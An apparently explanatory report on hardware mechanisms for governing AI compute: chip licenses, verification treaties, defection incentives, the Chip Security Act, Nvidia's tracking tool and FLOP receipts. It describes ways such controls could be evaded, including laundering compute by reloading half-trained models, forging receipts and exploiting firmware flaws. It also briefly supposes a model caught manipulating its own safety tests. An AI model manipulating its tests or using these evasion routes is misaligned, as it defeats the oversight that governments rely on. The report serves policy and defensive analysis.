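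These figures are close to the worst case. If the reason for refusing renewal arose at a random point in a 30-day term, the owner would have 15 days left on average, enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The calculation also assumes that the owner has no spare licenses. A spare 30-day license would double the time available, so a short term is useful only if the regulator also limits how many licenses an owner can hold.

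Weekly licenses for the cluster's 29,000 chips would require about 1.5 million signatures a year. Computers can easily produce that many, but officials could not seriously review every chip every week. They would probably approve most renewals automatically and look closely only when something had changed, such as a chip's owner or location. For an air-gapped cluster, someone would also have to carry in new files every week, and a mistake in any delivery could halt the chips.

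### Foster's plan for legislation

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a former particle physicist, has been working toward compulsory licenses since at least 2025, when he told Reuters that he wanted to prevent AI chips from starting up without a proper license under US export controls. Reuters noted that this would be more technically complex than verifying a chip's location. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored, would require location checks but only a study of licensing.

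In November 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Foster would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which advanced chips would need a license to operate. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), which summarizes the report, adds that the system would verify the license before a chip could connect. Foster also said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could meet the location requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, and the reported remark was about tracking, so it is not evidence that the company considers compulsory licenses feasible.

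In a May talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) gave more detail about how licensing might work. An owner would renew each license about every six months, and the chip would check the expiry date against a trusted timer when it started. Foster said Nvidia's modules already contain such a timer. He acknowledged that secure boot remained an unresolved problem, because Nvidia's public documents seemed to him inconsistent about whether a debugging mode could bypass it. He said exported chips could not be allowed to have such a mode.

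Checking a license only at startup would also leave a gap, because a chip that started the day before its license expired could keep working for months if it stayed on. Petrie's meter closes this gap by halting the chip during use. A bill that required a license check only before a chip connected would need a similar provision for chips already connected.

Judging by the figures for the reference cluster, a six-month term is long for interrupting a training run, but it makes more sense for Foster's other purposes. A smuggled chip that stops working within six months is a much worse investment than one that works for years. Foster also expects governments to require reports from the owners of large clusters, and regular renewals would give them a way to enforce that requirement. If Elon Musk decided he no longer had to report, Foster said, officials could raise the matter when his license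 came up for renewal.

Foster does not want the US president to decide alone who gets a license, since a refusal could be a political act. He proposes dividing the signing power among about six democracies that control essential parts of the chip supply chain. In his example, each would hold a key, and any four could issue a license. No government could approve or block a license alone, but three together could block one. The arrangement would survive the loss of one member, such as Taiwan in a war. More broadly, Foster hopes these governments would have to negotiate the conditions for a license, which would give international AI safety conferences something concrete to decide.

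## The case for using chips as evidence and leaving the finding to people

Under Foster's plan, any three of the six governments could stop a company's chips by refusing to sign its license. A verification-based agreement would not give governments that power. It would cover at least a large share of each state's data center chips, but the chips would only sign claims about their work, and the other governments would decide how to respond.

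Aarne and Petrie think this kind of agreement would probably be more stable than one based on a common ruleset, provided it would address the dangers that prompted it as long as nobody compromised the equipment. They prefer it even though both also helped design the devices that could enforce a ruleset.

### What a state could prove

According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, chips could help a developer prove how much computing power, what data and which training methods a training run used, and how many chips it ran on. Such proof would reduce the pressure to race that comes from suspecting a rival of cheating.

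Signed claims can also support conclusions about what a developer has not done. If the claims account for nearly all of the work done by a data center's chips, little capacity is left for a large secret run. Aarne and Petrie add that outsiders could match every publicly available model to a reported training run. A developer could then not release a secretly trained model without revealing the secret run, although it could still use the model internally.

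Signed records could even help a state convince others of bad news. Suppose a developer catches its model trying to manipulate its own safety tests and warns the rest of the world. A rival government might suspect that the warning is a trick to slow it down, but signed records of the incident would make the warning easier to believe.

States with only a few suitable devices could start by using them to test finished models, leaving training runs unverified. States could also exchange proofs informally at first and turn the practice into a treaty later.

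### Room for judgment

Because people interpret the evidence, a verification-based agreement can include standards that are too vague for a program to apply. In the imaginary treaty dispute over crashed runs, the developer could show its records and argue that a tenth of its computing produced nothing. The other states might accept that explanation once but become suspicious if the same thing happened every year.

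Context matters even more when the evidence is ambiguous. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. But the tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work. No published study gives a false positive rate for detecting training from power use alone. An unknown error rate is tolerable if an alarm only leads someone to ask a question, but it would be much harder to accept if the alarm shut down a data center.

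*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed, describes how governments could respond to such evidence in stages. The first stage is a request for clarification. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifying body could concentrate its checks on the suspicious data center, for example by sampling more of its work or interviewing more of its staff. It could then ask for more intrusive access, and in an extreme case its own inspectors might read the developer's code. As an emergency measure, it could demand that the state turn off some of its clusters during the investigation. The other governments could also impose a partial penalty before they were certain, so that a state could not get away with a serious violation by splitting it into many doubtful ones.

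All of this depends on the suspected state's cooperation or its fear of the consequences. Aarne and Petrie point out that under a verification-based agreement, a chip owner always knows what it is proving and can refuse a demand it considers illegal. A powerful state could still punish the refusal with sanctions. But it would have to apply that pressure through trade or diplomacy, which would also harm its own interests, and could not simply withhold a signature.

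Even an operating license can work as evidence. In one arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, a state would issue licenses to its own chips from a small set of machines known to the foreign verifier. The verifier would monitor all communication with those machines, so it would learn of every license, but it could not refuse one. A renewal request from a hidden cluster would therefore expose the cluster.

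### Evidence from outside the chips

Chip records cannot establish compliance by themselves, because a state might do its forbidden training elsewhere. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions. Did the state describe its declared work accurately? Did that work comply with the rules? Did the declared data centers do any other large-scale work? Does the state have hidden data centers, or many scattered chips that could together serve as one?

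A cheater will look for the violation that verifiers are worst at detecting. Suppose they would catch a false description of a training run 90 percent of the time but a hidden data center only 20 percent of the time. The cheater would build the hidden data center, so better chip records would not help. If the verifiers added a whistleblower program with a 50 percent chance of exposing the site, their chance of catching the cheater would rise to 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 60 percent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the two methods fail independently.

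Baker and colleagues identify six sources of evidence, which they call layers. They think each layer could eventually answer all four questions, with some help from related methods, so using several together would provide backups.

| Layer | Evidence it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Signed records of code, data and results | Attackers may find flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture |
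| Devices that tap the network between chips | Traffic that does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Sensors for power, temperature and similar signals | Signs of more computing than the state declared | Small violations disappear within the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programs | Deliberate reports from staff | A violator may use a few loyal people |
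| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans | Other states may be unable to check the claims |

The human sources are particularly useful for finding hidden sites. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an intelligence agency could look for unexplained buildings in satellite images or notice that a group of AI researchers had suddenly changed their habits. Inspectors could then visit the site. In nuclear arms control, national agencies have already identified undeclared military facilities for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to investigate.

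People can also help protect chip records from tampering. A state that wanted to falsify these records on a large scale would need specialists to find a weakness and staff to exploit it, and any of them might reveal the scheme. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. That is few enough for a verifier to identify most of the leading ones and offer them a safe way to report a violation.

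Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose that employees be allowed to see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. An engineer who had worked on a training run for 130 days would notice if the company had declared only 90. Regular in-person meetings with the verifiers would make it harder for a government to silence employees, and financial rewards could encourage them to speak.

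This advantage may shrink as AI systems take over more research and programming, because a developer will need fewer people. A government can already restrict a secret project to a small group that it watches closely. The methods also concern large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. Whistleblowers and power sensors would probably miss someone who misused a finished model on a few chips.

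The human methods could still be ready first, because they need little new technology. An agreement made soon would have to rely mainly on people, and would make more use of signed records from chips as the hardware matured. Ansari argues that this hardware needs to reveal tampering, much as IAEA safeguards do, but does not have to be impossible to break.

### When cheating pays

Evidence will keep states in an agreement only if they would rather comply than be caught. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model of two rival states or blocs. While both comply, the current balance of power holds and they avoid the major risks from AI. If one secretly breaks the agreement, the other leaves when it finds out, and the two race until one wins or a catastrophe ruins both.

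The model has four terms:

- U(C) is the value to a state of continued cooperation. Aarne and Petrie set it to 1 and measure other outcomes against it.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race. If U(W) is 1.5, a state considers victory one and a half times as good as cooperation.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI systems.
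- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins if it defects first, which means breaking the agreement before its rival does. It applies to races that do not end in catastrophe.

Aarne and Petrie give both losing and catastrophe a value of 0. A state that defects therefore gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe, which has a probability of 1 − P(doom), and the state then wins. Its expected gain is the value of winning multiplied by both probabilities. Cooperation is stable if this is less than the 1 that the state already has:

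U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) · P(W|D) < 1

Dividing both sides by the first two terms gives the greatest chance of winning that a first defector can have without being tempted:

P(W|D) < 1 ÷ [U(W) · (1 − P(doom))]

With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the limit is 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74. For defection to seem worthwhile, a state would have to believe that defecting first gave it an almost 75% chance of winning. If verifiers discovered the violation quickly, its rival could respond before the defector had built much of a lead, and the defector's chance of winning might stay close to 50%.

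The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. With U(W) = 2.5 and the same risk of catastrophe, the limit falls to 1 ÷ 2.25, or about 0.44. Cheating would then be attractive even if it gave a state no advantage, because an even chance of winning would be worth 2.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.125, and faster verification could not change that.

| Value of winning, U(W) | Limit on the first defector's chance if P(doom) = 0.1 | Same limit if P(doom) = 0.3 | P(doom) above which defecting never pays |
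|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

The last column corrects an error in the paper. Aarne and Petrie write that cooperation is stable for any P(W|D) if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), but the threshold should be 1 − 1/U(W). Cooperation is hardest to sustain when a defector is certain to win any race that avoids catastrophe. In that case P(W|D) = 1, and the inequality becomes U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which gives the corrected threshold. The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2.

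The published threshold is stricter than necessary for lower values of U(W) and too lenient for higher ones. If U(W) is 2.5 and P(doom) is 0.5, the agreement counts as stable under the published threshold, yet a state certain of winning would expect 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 from defecting. The error doesn't affect the limit of 0.74, which follows directly from the inequality.

Aarne and Petrie's choice of 1.5 for U(W) matters more. They consider it a reasonable compromise between a value near 1, for a state that cares little for further gains, and a value between 2 and 10, for a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their size. Governments of the second kind would often defect. For the risk of catastrophe, they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. They assume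 that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the future those researchers were considering. But a government will act on its own estimate of the danger, which could be much lower.

They acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the main example would drop from 0.74 to about 0.68. The model also leaves out how a defector gets caught. If the defector can keep a data center secret for years, its chance of winning could be close to 1, so how reassuring the result is depends on how well searches can find hidden sites.

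The same inequality applies to joining an agreement. With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, a leading state with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect 1.08 from staying out, slightly more than the 1 it would get by joining. The other side could make up the difference with concessions, such as a better share of the economic benefits.

### Sudden exit and one-sided escape

Aarne and Petrie argue that a verification-based agreement can discourage cheating because states can leave it at any moment, although this also seems to make it fragile. A state has less to gain from cheating first if its rivals can respond as soon as they discover the violation.

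Their greatest fear about binding rulesets is that one state will secretly escape while its rivals remain bound. Suppose states A and B each have a copy of the reference cluster, which can perform about 10²⁴ FLOP a day. A finds a firmware flaw and uses it to free all its chips from the rules at once, and B learns of this ten days later. Under a verification-based agreement, B could start the same forbidden work that day, so A's lead would be about 10²⁵ FLOP.

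Under a binding ruleset, B's chips would keep refusing. B could ask for a new ruleset, but A would have to sign it and would have a strong incentive to refuse. If B needed another 100 days to break the protection on its own chips, A's lead would grow to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A could do even more damage by refusing to sign any updates, because B's chips might then stop altogether when their current ruleset expired. Allowing other states to extend the old ruleset would prevent the shutdown but leave B bound by the old limits. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a disadvantage could lead important states to reject a binding ruleset.

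How serious this is depends on the flaw. If A had to open and alter its devices one at a time, it would gain little at first, and B might have time to respond. A software flaw that A could exploit on every device would be much worse, and Aarne and Petrie say designers would struggle to rule one out.

A sudden exit from a verification-based agreement is also dangerous, because states keep large numbers of unrestricted chips and could turn all of them to forbidden work within days of a collapse. In the model, a more dangerous race raises P(doom) and so makes defection less attractive. But if a government miscalculated and defected anyway, everyone would face that race. A verification-based agreement could therefore be less likely to fail, but its failure could do more harm.

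### If harm could follow within hours

People take time to reach a finding. If the reference cluster reported every three months, it could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP before anyone saw the evidence. With daily reports, the figure would be about 10²⁴. An investigation and any dispute over the evidence would add to the delay.

Baker and colleagues suggest that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. Penalties are easier to block. The IAEA, for example, checks compliance but leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a resolution. If one state cheated on an AI agreement based on verification, the other could resume its own training without waiting for a vote.

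Retaliation protects the cheated state's position in the race, but it does not stop the cheater. For a training run that takes months, the threat of retaliation may be enough, and other governments might still have time to intervene. If a violation could cause a catastrophe within hours, retaliation and whistleblower programs would both be too slow, and a chip that blocked the computation would be far more useful.

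Aarne and Petrie accept this exception. They write that verification alone would become unstable and dangerous if major states believed that a brief violation could cause catastrophic damage or give the violator a decisive advantage. In April 2025 they did not find this scenario particularly plausible, because near-real-time monitoring might leave the violator only hours. That judgment depends on a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, and on faster monitoring than any state has yet demonstrated.

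They also describe a compromise in which chips would block the training of certain especially dangerous models, while states would share verified test results for other powerful ones. If only a few kinds of computation could cause harm within hours, states could reserve binding rules for those. But states would have to define these computations precisely enough for a program to recognize them, and a state that secretly evaded the rules would be the only one able to run them.

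## The case against compulsory limits built into chips

Most objections to limits built into chips come from manufacturers and importing governments, and most arose in a dispute about smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and members of Congress want exported chips to report their location. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote shutdown technologies in Nvidia's chips. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents under three laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

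Fortune (2025) quoted an Nvidia spokesperson who denied that the company's chips had any backdoor (a hidden way into a system) that would let someone access or control them remotely. Nvidia published a longer reply in August, aimed at American lawmakers as much as at Beijing.

### A switch that strangers could use

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a kill switch, a control for disabling a chip remotely, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who stole the government's key or found a flaw in the mechanism could also turn off chips. Every chip would have the same mechanism, so one successful attack could reach them all. A flaw in the hardware would also be permanent. Nvidia prefers what security engineers call defense in depth, in which several safeguards overlap so that no single failure can shut down a system.

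Nvidia's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government kept access to the keys. Nvidia points out that researchers found fundamental flaws in it and that users lost confidence. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994, let users defeat the government's access and still encrypt their messages. This is better evidence that owners will get around a built-in control than that strangers will take it over, as Nvidia fears.

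The objection is strongest against a stop command sent over a network. Expiring licenses largely avoid it, since a stolen key could only keep chips running, but the regulator's signing key is still a single point of failure. If attackers destroyed it, weekly licenses would run out within days and every licensed chip would stop. Half-year licenses would leave more time for repairs, but refusing to renew a license would then take longer to stop a chip.

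Nvidia already has some of the power it warns about, because it alone can sign firmware for its chips. Anyone who stole its signing key could produce an update that disabled the chips. Owners would still have to install the update, but a rule that forced them to accept updates would remove that protection.

Nvidia also lists the medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars that use its processors. A rule can exempt these products, and the main American bill covers only chips designed or marketed for AI data centers.

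### Buyers who turn to other suppliers

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in a March statement by its chief executive, John Neuffer (SIA, 2026). He called the bill's on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that rushing to require them could undermine foreign trust in American chips.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares chips with compulsory limits to the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from or reconsidered buying the jet, partly because they worried about US control through its software. Chipmakers in Europe and Israel could attract customers with similar worries by offering products without American enforcement features, even if those products were no better. The comparison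 is imperfect because the three governments also worried about rising costs and wanted more strategic independence.

One reply is that buyers have few good alternatives to American chips. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes Huawei and other Chinese competitors as far behind American chipmakers in quality and scale. That lead gives American firms time, but China is investing heavily to close the gap, and a buyer worried about sovereignty may accept a slower chip.

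Supporters of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) also expect it to help some buyers. As first introduced, the bill included a finding that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to international partners. A Malaysian cloud company might accept a location check if it could then buy 10,000 chips instead of 1,000. Buyers would see this benefit only if the US government relaxed its controls, and Chinese buyers would gain nothing because the controls are meant to exclude them.

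The H20 dispute supports both sides. The Chinese regulator warned of remote shutdown even though Nvidia denied that its chips could be shut down remotely, so leaving out a switch does not guarantee a buyer's trust. But Nvidia could not truthfully have made that denial if American law had required a switch.

The objection also applies mainly to rules that one country imposes on its exports. If all the major chip-producing states adopted the same mechanism under a treaty, buyers would have no alternative supplier. Until then, every customer who switches to an unrestricted supplier also escapes the rules.

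### Locating a chip by timing a signal

Location verification is the least intrusive of the mechanisms in this dispute. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a fresh message and times the signed reply. If t is the time between sending the message and receiving the reply, and c is the speed of light, the greatest possible distance is:

d = c × t ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data center in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from a landmark in Singapore. Light in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the round trip takes at least 3 milliseconds, and network equipment and the signature add more. If the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,200 kilometers from Singapore, even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The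 Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometers away, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers from the landmark, a range that includes Hainan and part of southern China. But the chip might still be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. The test can clear a chip, but even if the landmark repeats it and keeps the fastest result, a slow reply never proves that someone has smuggled the chip.

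CSIS reports that critics fear owners could fool location checks with proxies, artificial delays or virtual private networks, which route traffic through another place. Those tricks work against a check based on internet addresses but not one based on response time, because every detour and delay makes the chip appear farther away. A machine in Malaysia could answer quickly on behalf of a chip in China, but only if it had that chip's private key. The security of a timing check therefore depends on how hard it is to extract the key or compromise the firmware that uses it.

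The location check would cost relatively little. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and each landmark about $25,000 a year. A network of 100 to 500 landmarks would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The check wouldn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data it was processing.

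A more serious difficulty is that when a chip fails to reply, it may be in China, in storage or behind a firewall, and someone has to find out which. Some data centers have no outside connection, and CSIS notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act would require exporters of AI chips to be able to show that nobody has diverted the chips to a prohibited destination, but it would not require chips to stop working. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the original House bill, offered a detailed version on June 28 (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). His amendment would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that a company exports or transfers abroad. Chips in the United States would be exempt.

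The definition of a mechanism includes timed signals, periodic audits at the buyer's premises, and periodic confirmations from an American company that it still controls the chips. The amendment does not direct the department to require any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. If the department accepted audits, an exporter could therefore comply without adding any new function to the chip.

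The department's final rule could also require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. A company might therefore have to report a chip that had only lost its connection. Officials would then investigate, so the Act provides evidence for a discretionary finding.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares the original bill with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which extended the deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days to a year. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived. The March version said the final rule "includes" a reporting duty, while Huizenga's June text says it "may include" one.

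Under Huizenga's text, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct" the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a device outside a permitted area. The Act therefore does not order the department to require a kill switch, but it does not expressly forbid the department from doing so. The department would also study stronger mechanisms within two years and could require those it found appropriate within another two.

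The amendment also accommodates the argument about lost buyers. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### Power over other people's computing

Even a secure kill switch is open to the objection that its rightful holder might abuse it. Nvidia compares a chip with a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. A government could build a switch to stop smugglers and later use it against a political opponent or an ally in a trade dispute.

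Supporters of chip controls cite the same power as part of the idea's appeal. *Can hardware save us from software*, which presents hardware checks as a possible way to enforce AI agreements, contains the sentence "If you control AI hardware, you control AI." If that is right, chip controls are valuable to anyone who wants to control AI, whatever their purpose.

The best reply is to limit what any one party can do with the mechanism. Foster's shared signing keys and a uniform ruleset would both do this, but neither would stop a coalition from imposing a bad rule on everyone. A chip that can only report gives a government less to abuse, but it would still reveal where that government's rivals keep their computing power. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara and colleagues support further work on such mechanisms and list protecting chip owners' secrets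 as an open challenge.

### Whether ordinary enforcement is enough

Critics of the Act propose other ways to curb smuggling. CSIS recommends more money and staff for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. It also recommends posting more officials to transit hubs such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and sharing more intelligence with allies. It wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to test chip mechanisms before Congress requires them. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* also calls for more funding for the bureau instead of compulsory tracking.

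A chip's location reveals little about its use, which is a strong point in favor of this argument. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one abroad over the internet, and the chip will pass every location check. CSIS proposes requiring cloud companies to verify customers who rent computing power for high-risk work, much as banks verify account holders.

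Supporters answer that more inspectors would still need to know where to look. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country through a shell company, relabel them and send them on to China, after which the shell company disappears. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and replace labels. Dummy servers might fool an inspector who counted boxes, but they could not produce a signed reply from the missing chips. The allegations therefore support signal checks more than the audits that the Act would also allow.

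How far ordinary enforcement can replace a chip limit depends on whom the rule is meant to bind. A large American developer has a known address and assets a court can seize, so a fine may be enough to make it report a training run. Ordinary enforcement is weaker against smugglers and rival states, and against irreversible harm.

### Fleet Intelligence and the December agreement

In its 2025 statement, Nvidia offered another alternative, optional software that customers controlled. Fleet Intelligence, its chip-tracking tool, began on those terms in December 2025. Customers install a program that sends information such as temperature, workload and location to a service run by Nvidia. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reported that the program could not disable a GPU, the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI. Jacobs also thought it unlikely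 to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to take part.

Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a November 2026 Bloomberg report, cloud companies in the region had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. On November 30, Nvidia announced a wider requirement for foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. It also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no penalty for refusing.

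Three days later, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, approved including the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. The sources described the changes to the Act as minimal. At the time of the report, negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the defense bill, so the wording of Huizenga's amendment could still change.

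These events weaken the objection that tracking is infeasible. In March, the SIA called the Act's mechanisms untested, and by the end of November its member Nvidia was requiring a location tool. But the number of chips the tool covers measures how widely customers have adopted it, not how well it detects smuggling. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the tool works with three generations of chips but offers cryptographic attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It therefore offers no attestation for the H100, which belongs to the older Hopper generation, and this makes it harder to tell whether an operator has falsified a report.

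The argument that compulsory limits would drive buyers away also looks somewhat weaker, since Nvidia has decided to impose tracking on its own customers. But it did so under heavy pressure, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to testify in Congress about chips that had reached China. Customers who need scarce chips may also accept terms now that they would reject once they had another supplier. Sales over the next few years will be better evidence than the announcement of whether tracking drives buyers away.

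Neither Fleet Intelligence nor Huizenga's text requires a chip that someone can turn off, so neither changes the security objection to kill switches. Fleet Intelligence does create a smaller risk, because an attacker who broke into Nvidia's service might learn where many of the world's AI chips are.

The fear that control will expand has gained some support. In less than a year, Fleet Intelligence went from optional to a condition of partnership, and then became mandatory for a class of foreign customers. Foster plans to follow the Act with a bill for compulsory licenses. Nvidia's move was a company's decision about monitoring, so it does not show that governments would abuse a shutdown power. But in 2025 Nvidia said that the user's "knowledge and consent" distinguished its software from a backdoor, and a neocloud that must install Fleet Intelligence is less free to refuse.

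A location check does not identify who is using a chip, so it does not solve the problem of remote access. In November 2026, the Commerce Department introduced new rules on renting advanced chips from abroad, which Nvidia said it would apply worldwide. Those rules depend on cloud companies knowing their customers.

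## What a single chip can know about a training run

A timed signal can show roughly where a chip is, but a limit on training concerns what the chip is doing. Each chip on the reference cluster adds about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to the 100-day run. A chip answering users' questions at the same pace would record the same number, so a limit of 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip would stop both. A developer could also get around the limit by training on 58,000 chips for 50 days, because each chip would then do only half as much.

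### What the chip can record

AI chips already measure a good deal about their own work. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and the data passing over its links. But these counters exist for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them weak evidence when a chip's owner wants to cheat. Petrie and Aarne recommend comparing several independent measurements, because the owner would then have to falsify all of them consistently.

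Even perfect measurements would leave gaps:

| Part of the chip's work | What the chip can record | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | How many calculations it has performed, and of what kind | Whether they belong to a run on 100 chips or 100,000 |
| Memory | The piece of the model and the data it currently holds | The rest of the model, and where the data came from |
| Firmware | Which version is running | What the owner wants the computation for |
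| Traffic | How much data enters and leaves, and when | What other machines did to the data before, or will do with it afterwards |

A single chip can hold a very small piece of the model in memory. A model with 10¹² weights, at two bytes each, takes 2 terabytes. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold 4 percent of it, which is not enough to test what the finished model can do.

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed leaving these gaps to auditors. As Petrie and Aarne summarize his scheme, each chip would copy its memory at random moments and store a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would later give auditors the full copies, along with the code and data that explained how each one led to the next. Auditors could then reconstruct the run, but they would learn many of the developer's secrets, and the chip itself would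 not assess compliance. Later designs try to have the devices do more of the checking.

### Adding up receipts

The receipts that flexHEG devices send with their results are hard to add up without counting some work twice. Suppose device A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to device B. B performs another 1,000 and returns its result with a receipt for 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two devices have performed only 3,000 together. Chips in a real run exchange results constantly, so the error would grow quickly.

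Petrie and Aarne avoid this by making each receipt an itemized list:

1. Every device restarts with an empty memory and its counter at zero.
2. The counter rises as the device's AI chip works.
3. When the device sends data, it attaches its whole list, with a separate entry for each device whose work contributed.
4. The receiving device merges that list with its own. It adds any device it has not yet listed, and where both lists contain the same device, it keeps the higher figure.
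5. The sum of the merged list is the computing that could have influenced the data the device now holds. The device compares this sum with the limit.

In the example, A's list would show 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total however often they exchange results.

The lists are short enough to be practical. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list covering the whole reference cluster would take about 0.8 megabytes. A full record of the instructions would take about 2.5 petabytes for the cluster over 100 days, based on Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10 kilobytes per second for each chip.

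Data from outside the system has no receipt, so a developer could stop a run at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, restart the devices, and reload the half-trained model disguised as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering" and suggest two defenses. A device could accept a large file only if an auditor had inspected it, confirmed that people produced the contents, and signed its hash. Or it could accept only files whose hashes an auditor had recorded some months earlier. With a three-month delay, a developer could still reach 10²⁷ FLOP in ten runs of 10²⁶, but the nine waits would add 27 months.

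Users' questions can't wait three months, so the devices would have to let in small amounts of unexplained data and keep a running total. Both defenses also bring people back into the process, because someone has to decide whether a file is what the developer says it is.

The receipts also depend on the encryption between devices. Each device shares a single key with all its recipients, so an attacker who broke into one recipient could forge data from every device that sends to it, presumably with false receipts attached. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices occasionally use their private keys, which the recipients do not have, to sign a summary of what they have sent.

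Even a correct total does not show whether a chip is training a model further or only using it. A chip that loads a finished model to serve users also loads the model's receipt, so its total starts at the amount of compute used in the entire training run.

### Accounting for all the capacity

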